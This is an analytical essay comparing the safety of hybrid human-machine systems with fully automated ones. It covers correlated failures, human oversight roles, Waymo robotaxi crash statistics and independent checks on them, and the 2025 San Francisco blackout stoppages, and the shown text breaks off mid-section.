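# Are hybrid human-machine systems safer than fully automated ones? Individual, systemic and societal safety compared

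## Individual, systemic and societal safety, and how failures become correlated

In a hybrid human-machine system, a machine does much of the work and people operate it, approve its decisions, monitor it, assist it remotely or repair it. Examples include an airliner on autopilot with two pilots in the cockpit, and a hospital where a program marks suspicious spots on X-rays and a radiologist decides what to do about them. A fully automated system completes its task with no person acting during normal operation. The usual example is a driverless taxi. The boundary is blurry, since many systems called "fully automated" still need human help when they run into difficulty.

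Whether human involvement makes an automated system safer depends a good deal on which kind of safety is meant. For driverless taxis, individual safety is a passenger's chance of being hurt on a trip. Systemic safety concerns whether every taxi in the fleet could fail at around the same time. Societal safety concerns what happens if a city comes to depend on the taxis, including whether ambulances can still get through, who is responsible for an injury, and how people would travel if the service ended. A design can do well on one of these and badly on another.

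### How to measure each level

Individual safety concerns how likely one person is to be harmed per trip, mile, flight or decision. It is measured by dividing the number of harms by the exposure, which would be counted in scans for a radiologist and cases for a judge. For American drivers, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a fatal crash rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. Regulators sometimes set a limit on such rates. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets the limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. It treats anything below one in a million per year as broadly acceptable.

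Systemic safety is how unlikely it is that many parts of a system fail at once or bring each other down. Describing it takes a distribution (how often one part fails, how often ten fail together, how often all of them do) rather than a single rate. Economists think about banks in the same way. Kaufman and Scott (2003) define systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, rather than just individual parts, and they treat correlation among the parts as evidence of it. A cluster of failed banks in one country suggests that something connects them, whereas a single failure is bad luck or bad management.

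Engineers who deal with chemical plants and railways usually plot this distribution as an F-N curve, which shows how often accidents kill N or more people for each number N. A limit on the curve differs from a limit on individual risk because it caps how often accidents of a given size may happen. HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. The regulator derived this limit from a cluster of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements, so the limit rests on a political decision at least as much as on a calculation.

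In engineering documents, "societal risk" means the chance of many deaths in a single event, so it measures systemic rather than societal safety. HSE treats it as one part of a wider category, "societal concerns", which also covers unfairly distributed risks and the loss of public trust after a disaster.

Individual and systemic safety can rank the same activities in opposite orders. *Risk of disasters in transport* (Elvik, 1999) defines a disaster as an accident that kills more than 20 people and estimates one every 11 years in air transport, every 25 years at sea, every 100 years on the railways, and about every 46,500 years on the roads. Fatal road accidents are frequent, but each usually kills only a few people, because a car holds few people and each car has its own driver. The second reason no longer applies if thousands of cars run the same program. It would also become unclear what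 an F-N curve should count. If one software fault caused fifty separate crashes across a city within an hour, a traditional accident table would record fifty small accidents and no disaster.

Societal safety is the ability of a society that relies on a system to still respond to emergencies, hold someone responsible, share the risk fairly and do without the system. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Societal safety in a new era*, the term entered public debate in Norway through a government commission on vulnerability in 2000, after a hurricane and large floods showed how poorly the country was organised for disasters. A White Paper the following year defined it as society's ability to keep important functions going and to protect citizens' lives, health and basic needs under stress. The definition used here is narrower because it concerns dependence on a particular system.

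No single number covers all four. Emergency capacity can be measured in, for example, minutes of delay to a fire engine. Accountability depends on whether an injured person can find somebody who had the power to prevent the harm and a duty to answer for it. The ability to do without the system depends on whether alternatives still exist and whether anyone remembers how to run them. Averages can hide how unevenly a risk is shared. HSE put the yearly risk of death from domestic gas in Britain at 1 in 1,510,000 across the population in the late 1990s, within the broadly acceptable range. The public remained concerned, and the regulator cracked down, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, in danger.

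### Why driverless cars outgrew the older definitions

The car industry's definitions of safety come from a time when every car had a driver. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that the definitions depend so heavily on this assumption that they don't work for driverless cars.

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, meaning physical injury to people, and hazards arise from equipment malfunctions. In practice, engineers list the hazards, reduce each one until it is acceptable, and call the car safe. The standard does not explicitly require them to add the risks together or look for connections between them. A companion standard, ISO 21448, extends this approach to cars that work as designed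 but whose design is inadequate, for instance because a sensor's range is too short. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment as losses and recommends summing the total risk.

In public, the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise preferred a test called "positive risk balance", which roughly means doing less harm than a human driver would.

Koopman and Widen compared these definitions with what had happened on American streets. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody could definitively show that any of these cases had injured a person. Often the car had stopped because it could not determine how to proceed, which lowers the chance of a crash but can leave a fire engine stuck behind it. Under the older definitions, it is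 hard to fault that car. Leveson's *Safety-III* explains that safety depends on the surroundings in a way that reliability does not. A gun can fire just as reliably in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, but firing it is safe only in the desert.

The older definitions could leave the surroundings out because the driver took care of them. Koopman and Widen list four jobs that drivers did without anyone writing them into a standard:

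- Drivers cope with an open world, where a large number of individually rare events add up to a risk that no test programme can fully remove.
- They enforce the limits of the vehicle, for example by staying home in a storm. A machine has to recognise for itself that it is out of its depth, and this is hard when the thing it fails to recognise was missing from its training. Too few people in yellow clothing in the training data, and the car may not see a construction worker as a person.
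- They fit into a larger system that nobody designed as a whole. Someone who sees a big fire a few blocks ahead will usually turn off and keep clear of the fire crews.
- They are subject to law and to ordinary ideas of fairness. Of the 74 fire department reports, 11 came from around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district with a great many emergency calls.

Their replacement definitions require an engineer to count negative effects on society at large as losses. Risk covers the probability of a loss *or a pattern of losses*, weighted by how much the consequences matter to the people affected, and the notes to the definition explicitly include correlated and unfairly distributed losses. Safety then means satisfying a set of constraints, one of which is low overall risk. In the terms above, these definitions add systemic and societal safety to a vocabulary that mostly covered individual safety.

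The definitions are weakest on constraints, because they contain no rule for deciding whose constraint takes priority. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. They say, surely correctly, that some stakeholders would find this a problem, but refusing the technology would mean more deaths overall. They present their proposal as the start of a discussion, which seems right, because it establishes that a lower average is not enough to settle the matter but leaves open how much it should count.

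### The same average with a different distribution

An average can hide a catastrophe even when nobody disputes the data. The blog Unintended Consequences compares a month with 100 accidents on each of its 30 days to a month with none for 29 days and 3,000 on the last. The totals are identical, but no hospital system would regard the two months as equivalent.

Suppose two fleets each have 1,000 machines, and each machine fails on one day in 1,000. In the first fleet the failures are independent, while in the second they all have a common cause, meaning a single fault or event that makes every machine fail together. Someone using one machine faces the same risk of failure in either fleet.

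| | Independent failures | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of failures per day | about 1 | 999 |
| Days with no failure at all | 37% | 99.9% |
| Ten or more machines fail on one day | about once in 25,000 years | once in 2.7 years |
| All 1,000 fail on one day | effectively never | once in 2.7 years |

The variance in the number of failures is the average squared distance from the mean. If n machines each fail with probability p, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is n·p(1−p)·[1 + (n−1)ρ]. For 1,000 machines with p = 0.001, the variance is 0.999 when ρ is 0 and 999 when ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.01, which would look negligible in most studies, already multiplies the variance by about eleven, because each machine has 999 others to be correlated with.

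Correlated failures also slow recovery. A repair crew that can fix five machines a day will almost always keep up with the independent fleet, because more than five fail on the same day less than once in four years. The same crew would need 200 days to restore the other fleet. So a system's resilience, its ability to keep working under an unforeseen disturbance and to recover from it, depends on how failures are distributed, even when the crew, the machines and the failure rate are the same.

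A good record is also weak evidence of systemic safety, because owners can't easily tell from experience which fleet they have. Over a year, the independent fleet will have about 365 failures. The fleet with the common cause has a 69% chance of having none, and its owners might reasonably conclude that their machines are much more reliable.

Correlation can also reduce losses. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) gives the example of two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time. If it takes two errors to cause a loss, the loss occurs in 4% of cases when the errors are independent and 20% when they are fully shared. If a single error is enough, losses occur in 36% of cases with independent errors and 20% with shared ones. The table shows the same pattern. A factory that has to shut down whenever any machine is broken would do much better with the fleet that has 99.9% clear days. Shared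 failure is dangerous where people rely on one part to work when another has failed, or where the damage grows faster than the number of failures. These conditions apply to emergency services, power supplies and most disasters.

Failures can become correlated when machines share a program or supplier, which is called monoculture, or depend on the same mobile network. Shared dependencies like these have stopped whole fleets of robotaxis at once. A failure can also spread when one part's load shifts to the next and causes that to fail too. Human drivers are not fully independent either, since ice and public holidays affect many of them at once. But as Unintended Consequences points out, one person's bad driving does not generally spread to other drivers, whereas a software bug or a hack can reach every car that runs the software.

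### When two checkers make the same mistake

The case for keeping a person in the system is often that two checkers are better than one, and the same arithmetic governs how much better. Let one checker err with probability e1 and the other with probability e2. Give each a variable that is 1 when the checker errs and 0 otherwise. The probability that both err is the product of the two error rates plus the covariance of the two variables, a quantity that *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls excess joint error. Writing the covariance in terms of the error correlation ρ gives:

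P(both err) = e1·e2 + ρ·√(e1(1−e1)·e2(1−e2))

Suppose a person misses 10% of dangerous cases and a machine misses 5%. Out of 10,000 dangerous cases, the machine alone would miss 500. Adding a person whose errors are independent of the machine's (ρ = 0) reduces that to 50. If ρ is 0.3, adding the person reduces it only to about 246, roughly five times as many. The person still catches about half of what the machine missed, which may be well worth having, but multiplying the two error rates would have predicted 90%.

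*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for judging an AI tool by what it adds to a person's work. In one of its examples, the person misses 20% of hazards and a weak AI misses 40%. Multiplying these rates gives a joint miss rate of 8%, a gain of 12 percentage points over the person alone. The paper states that the argument requires weakly correlated errors. If the correlation (ρ) were 0.3, the joint miss rate would be about 14% and the gain would shrink to 6 points. The calculation also assumes that one correct alarm is enough, meaning nobody dismisses it as false.

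Correlation matters even more for rare errors, which are the main concern in safety-critical systems. Two checkers that each err once in 1,000 cases will both err once in a million cases if their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.3, they will both err about once in 3,300. Nearly all the danger then comes from the second term of the formula, and we can learn almost nothing about it from each checker's accuracy alone.

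Human and machine errors are correlated partly because some cases, such as a blurred X-ray, are hard for both, and partly because of how the two work together. A person who sees the machine's answer before forming an opinion may accept it without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias, and so repeat its errors.

### Tight coupling

Parts can also fail together without a common cause if one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of such failures in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* summarises the theory. Perrow sorted systems by their complexity and their coupling. By complexity he meant the potential for parts to interact in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand.

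In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must happen in a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. There is little slack in supplies or staff, and the only buffers are the ones designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay, reorder and improvise. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it breaks, people understand what is happening but cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a substitute can take over an absent teacher's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision next month. Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, with nuclear plants as the leading example. He argued that small failures in these systems will sooner or later combine in a way that defeats the safeguards, however hard people try to prevent it.

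The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures, each of which the staff could easily have handled on its own. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and made things worse, and over half of the core melted. The insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident, with a fresh view of the situation, prevented a complete meltdown. The accident is therefore evidence that people can both worsen a failure and contain it, depending partly on when they become involved.

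Perrow also argued that tightly coupled systems need central control, because the response has to be immediate, while complex systems need local control, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. He doubted that an organisation could have both at once, and concluded that society should abandon or drastically redesign some of the most dangerous systems.

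Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's diagnosis but find his conclusion too pessimistic. In their view, he considered only one remedy, redundancy, meaning spare parts and extra checks. They agree that redundancy can backfire, as it did at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also loosen the coupling. In air traffic control, for example, controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart that somebody can correct a mistake before it matters. This seems the stronger position, at least where people are willing to pay for the slack. Human oversight needs slack too, because a person who checks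 a machine is a form of redundancy that works only if there is time to intervene.

### Five jobs for people

"Keeping a human in the loop" can refer to different jobs. An **operator** performs part of the task directly, as a pilot does when landing by hand. An **approver** must agree before the machine's proposal goes ahead. A **monitor** watches a machine that is already acting and steps in if something looks wrong. A **remote helper** responds to queries from a driverless vehicle or guides it around an obstacle. A **repairer** has no part in normal operation and gets the system working again after it fails. One person may do several of these jobs within an hour.

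These human roles differ in how much time the person has and what the person must notice unaided. An approver gets a prompt for every decision, and the system waits, so the main danger is agreeing out of habit. A monitor gets no prompt and must spot the problem, understand it and act while the machine keeps running. Koopman and Widen observe that driverless cars can only spread widely if they rarely need remote help, so each remote helper will serve many vehicles. That works while the requests for help are independent. If a power cut leaves every car in the city needing help, the requests all arrive at once, and the helpers become another dependency shared by the whole fleet. Repairers do little for the safety of any single trip, but a society's ability to recover from a failure, or to do without the machine for a while, depends largely on them.

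### Four views of what people add

Leveson says that engineers have long left people in systems they could have automated, because people handle the unexpected better. Those who favour full automation argue that people are the main source of error because they get tired, drunk and distracted, so a machine that does the whole job will be safer and each task left to people is a weakness. Leveson reproduces a well-known table by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel that presents seeing people as a liability as the traditional attitude, but she denies that it ever was. *Accidents, Normal* notes that investigators tend to blame operators first, since retraining an operator is much cheaper than rebuilding a plant, so the statistics on human error also need some care.

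Others see people as an independent safeguard because people and machines make different mistakes, so each catches what the other misses. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2002) treats a person and a program reading X-rays for signs of cancer as such a redundant pair. How well this safeguard works depends on ρ, the correlation between human and machine errors, which experiments on people and AI deciding together can estimate.

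A gloomier view is that partial automation combines the weaknesses of both. The machine does the routine work, so the person loses attention and practice and is no longer ready when the machine hands over the hardest moments. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a crash that fits it, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway in 2016 and the Tesla's driver died. The car's system could not identify the truck, and American investigators found that the design had let the driver rely too much on the automation and disengage from driving for long periods. Both safeguards failed together, and the automation had contributed to the human failure.

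The last view is that the answer depends on speed and coupling. A person can't react in time to a fault that spreads in milliseconds, but can stop a disaster that no designer foresaw if there are minutes or hours to spare. This view seems the most plausible of the four, but it is also the easiest to fit to any accident afterwards. It is of little use unless we can use it to identify in advance the systems in which people will help. It would be undermined if people regularly rescued very fast systems or regularly failed in slow ones.

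## Robotaxi crash rates compared with human drivers

The best evidence that a car can be safer without a driver comes from Waymo. In September 2026, Waymo published crash data for the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven through the end of June with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By Waymo's estimate, the cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

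Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, a reduction of 82.12% before rounding. That implies human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars had about 183. The same calculation for crashes causing serious injury or death gives about 58 expected and 3 observed. Three is a small number, and a few more may turn up because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time. But even ten serious crashes would be 83% fewer than expected.

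Most types of injury crash fell steeply, with one partial exception:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
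| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Nearly half of the crashes avoided would have happened at intersections. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of the remaining crashes, and in most of them a human driver hit the robotaxi.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Robotaxi and human crash rates are hard to compare because crashes are reported differently for the two groups. Robotaxi companies must report any crash with an alleged injury to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road regulator. Human drivers often don't report their crashes to anyone, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police.

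Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crash rates are generally higher in dense parts of a city. Finally, it raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police.

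That last correction raises the benchmark by about 47%. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes would drop from 1,024 to roughly 696, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%. Waymo does not apply this correction to airbag deployments or serious injuries.

The comparison ignores fault. If someone runs into a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo, just as it would count against a human driver in the benchmark. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers hit each other, the benchmark gains one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a robotaxi usually crashes with someone outside its fleet and so adds only one vehicle to Waymo's count. American drivers had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Using the lower figure would overstate robotaxis' crash rate relative to human drivers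 by over 70%.

The average human driver is in one respect a fairly easy benchmark to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. About 30% of American road deaths involve a driver over the legal alcohol limit, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. Waymo says it can't build a benchmark for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But even if a sober, attentive driver had only half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than that driver's.

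### Checks on the company's numbers

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers has barely changed as its mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo's researchers put the reduction at 80% after 7.1 million miles. It is now 82% after nearly forty times that distance. *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025) reports that a peer-reviewed analysis in between, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes.

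Insurance liability claims, unlike Waymo's crash counts, depend on who was responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared the company's claims with those of human drivers. In 3.8 million miles of Waymo driving, property damage claims were 76% less frequent and there were no bodily injury claims. In a later study of 25 million miles, property damage claims were 88% less frequent and bodily injury claims 92% less frequent. Compared with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

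Waymo contributed to all of these studies, and Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluation. The best response so far is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The researchers took the reports that robotaxi companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, merged duplicates, and excluded incidents that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or happened under manual driving, which left 736 crashes. They then judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

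Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that period and had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly what the company found by another method.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that the sample is small and that the researchers cleaned it heavily. The sample size isn't much of a problem, because human drivers would have had about 203 reportable crashes over the same distance and the Waymos had 64, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

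The data cleaning is a better objection, because the result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would report. If they had counted all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes, its crash rate would have been 83% higher than that of human drivers. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out. Across all the companies, 16% of the excluded reports mentioned some police involvement. Adding back that share of Waymo's excluded crashes would leave its rate about 44% below the human one.

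The descriptions are a weak point because the operators write them. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to a larger set of reports, including 512 in which the operator had named a police agency elsewhere on the form. The model labelled 47% of those 512 as not reportable, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police. Outside researchers can't recover details that operators omitted by rereading the descriptions.

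The results differ most in San Francisco. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues found an injury rate about 76% lower and a rate of all reportable crashes only 35% lower. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. The IIHS benchmark also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, where driving is presumably easier than in the city, so it is probably too strict a comparison for robotaxis. Correcting for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 of the difference, which leaves a large factor of 3.6 to be explained by geography and data quality. San Francisco is the city where Waymo's benchmark most needs outside checking.

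Waymo's results can't be applied to other companies. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but most competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Insurers also want more data before they set prices. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that their trade association NAMIC is still asking for credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims.

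### What the mileage can reveal about deaths

It is much harder to tell whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives a national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 the year before. At the 2025 rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. If deaths occur independently, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 5% chance of recording none over that distance, so even zero deaths would barely distinguish Waymo's fatality rate from the average.

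This calculation is a little unfair to Waymo, as is counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles, because two vehicles can be in the same crash. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate records one death, but both cars have had a fatal crash. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. The chance of none would be about 1 in 400, and the chance of one or none under 2%.

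A record of one fatal crash or none would be real evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. But if the cars were twice as safe, with three fatal crashes expected instead of six, they would have only a 20% chance of achieving that record, so even a halving of the death rate would probably not show up in the data.

Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to compare fatal crash rates, and it doesn't publish deaths separately. It counts them under "serious injury or worse", which contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal, apart from any cases with unknown status. Three fatal crashes would be consistent with an average driver. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software driving in them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results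 are encouraging, but a simulation can only include dangers that its designers thought of.

It is reasonable to guess that a fleet with far fewer serious injuries also causes fewer deaths, but fatal crashes are rare and could come from situations that account for few ordinary injuries.

### Whether the risk has moved to someone else

In Waymo's data, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists each had over 80% fewer injury crashes than the human-driver benchmark. The data don't show the outcome Koopman and Widen worried about, in which a technology lowers the average crash rate while making roads more dangerous for pedestrians.

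Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of cyclist crashes was 1.19 times that of human drivers. This estimate is based on three crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so it is compatible with anything from a large reduction to nearly four times the risk. Waymo's longer record is better evidence, with 9 cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected.

The IIHS study does not support the suspicion that robotaxis drive so cautiously that other people run into them more often. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did human drivers, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymo's cars ran into the back of others 91% less often than human drivers did. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that had caused an injury or set off an airbag, and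 in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. That share is large mainly because Waymo's rates for other kinds of crash are even further below those of human drivers.

Robotaxi crashes injure fewer people partly because the cars are often empty. About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside when they crashed. Jang estimated the effect of empty cars for robotaxis from several companies, using crashes above a minimum severity. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless robotaxis' crashes and 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the robotaxi had people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

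A city benefits when the cars that crash are empty, unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cancel the benefit. But empty miles don't make an individual passenger any safer. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat, and its cars' own airbags deployed 95% less often than the benchmark. The 82% figure probably overstates how much safer a passenger is from injury, but empty cars can't explain most of the difference in crashes.

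A more serious gap comes from counting a crash only if Waymo's car was part of the collision. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although it wasn't qualified for freeways, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got around it safely, but the next, an SUV, hit a pickup truck while trying to pass. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two of its passengers complained of back pain. Understanding AI's account describes no contact with the Waymo. Waymo leaves such crashes out because police records don't list human-driven cars that made no contact. This treats both kinds of car alike, but it misses some of the harm done by a car that stops in a bad place. Fleet-wide stoppages like those in San Francisco and Wuhan could be almost absent from these statistics.

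### A person supervising the software

These comparisons are between robotaxis and human drivers. To find out whether people make an automated car safer, we would want to compare the same software with and without a supervising driver. Even Waymo's cars have some human help, because the company has replaced the operator with a remote helper.

Little evidence directly compares automated cars that have a safety driver with those that don't. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated test cars in San Francisco with a safety driver aboard crashed about as often as human drivers. This gives little support to the idea that a human and a machine together are safer than one alone, but the result concerns older software that was still in testing.

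The IIHS data are weak evidence that safety drivers prevent some of the software's mistakes. The automated car struck the other vehicle in 1 of 41 reportable crashes with only a driver in the vehicle, and in 11 of 64 with nobody in the driver's seat and no remote operator listed. But the companies and the software differ between the two groups, and nobody has published the supervised mileage, so the data can't show how much a safety driver helps.

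Ordinary car buyers get a different hybrid, in which systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise steer and control the speed while the driver must stay alert and ready to take over. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that drivers' attention fades because supervising is monotonous, and that many drivers trust the system too much. In 2024, IIHS compared Nissan and BMW cars with and without such features and found little evidence that the features prevented crashes.

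Combining people and machines works better when the person drives and the machine watches for hazards, as with automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a reduction of about 50% in crashes where the equipped car runs into the one ahead. These make up about a quarter of all crashes, so emergency braking would prevent roughly one in eight of all crashes. A computer doesn't get bored waiting for the rare moment when it has to act. This suggests that the poor results of partial automation have more to do with making the person do the monitoring than with combining people and machines.

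Tesla also publishes figures for miles driven between crashes with its supervised software, but they aren't comparable with Waymo's. Owners choose when to switch the software on, and they can take over when the driving gets difficult. A low crash rate would therefore reflect how driver and software perform together on the trips drivers chose, and we couldn't use it to predict what would happen if the driver stopped paying attention. Waymo's driverless miles are easier to interpret because nobody in the car is correcting the software's mistakes.

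The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is the clearest example of supervision failing. An Uber test car with a safety driver aboard struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to prevent false alarms. The safety driver was supposed to cover for these limitations, but she was watching a television programme on her phone.

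The investigators gave the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for weak oversight of its drivers and doing too little about complacency. As in the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, the automation had made it easier for the driver to look away. A safety driver's presence can also make a design look safer than it is, and engineers may leave out other protections because they assume that someone is watching.

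### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

Advocates of driverless cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from an NHTSA report by Singh (2015), *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*. Investigators examined 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 and gave each a "critical reason", which is often the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of cases, and to the vehicle, the environment and unknown reasons in about 2% each.

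The report warns against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. If a driver brakes too late on a badly lit road in a car with worn tyres, the late braking may be the critical reason, but better lighting or tyres could have prevented the crash.

The slogan also implies that removing drivers would remove 94% of crashes. That would follow only if the machine made no serious mistakes of its own and nothing else went wrong. Because the survey included only crashes, it can't show how often drivers avoid them, for example by noticing a child behind a parked car and slowing down.

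Waymo's data are much better evidence for automation, because they include the software's mistakes and account for the miles driven. Its driverless cars still had about 18% of the expected number of injury crashes, largely because the other cars on the road had human drivers.

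## When robotaxi fleets stop at the same time

Waymo's cars have a good crash record, but during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 they made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. A few of them got in the way of firefighters and an ambulance. Three months later, about 100 driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan in a single evening. In both cities, the people who were supposed to help the cars were too busy or out of reach.

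### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation owned by the power company PG&E caused the blackout. SFist places the substation at Eighth and Mission streets. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 homes and businesses lost power, nearly a third of the company's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark over a large area, police directed traffic, and the city advised people to stay at home.

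Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where cars halt and take turns. Sometimes it also asks a person at a remote assistance centre to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The remote helper acted as an approver, and on this afternoon hundreds of cars might need the same approval.

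Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that license robotaxis. Some traffic lights were out by noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo began to recall some cars because its own buildings had lost power. Around 5 pm the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

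Waymo kept taking passengers for most of an hour after the requests surged. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company did not immediately cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. That protocol is sensible for each passenger, but it kept cars on streets that the city was trying to clear.

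### Counting the stops

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes where the car can't proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. On the same day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals successfully.

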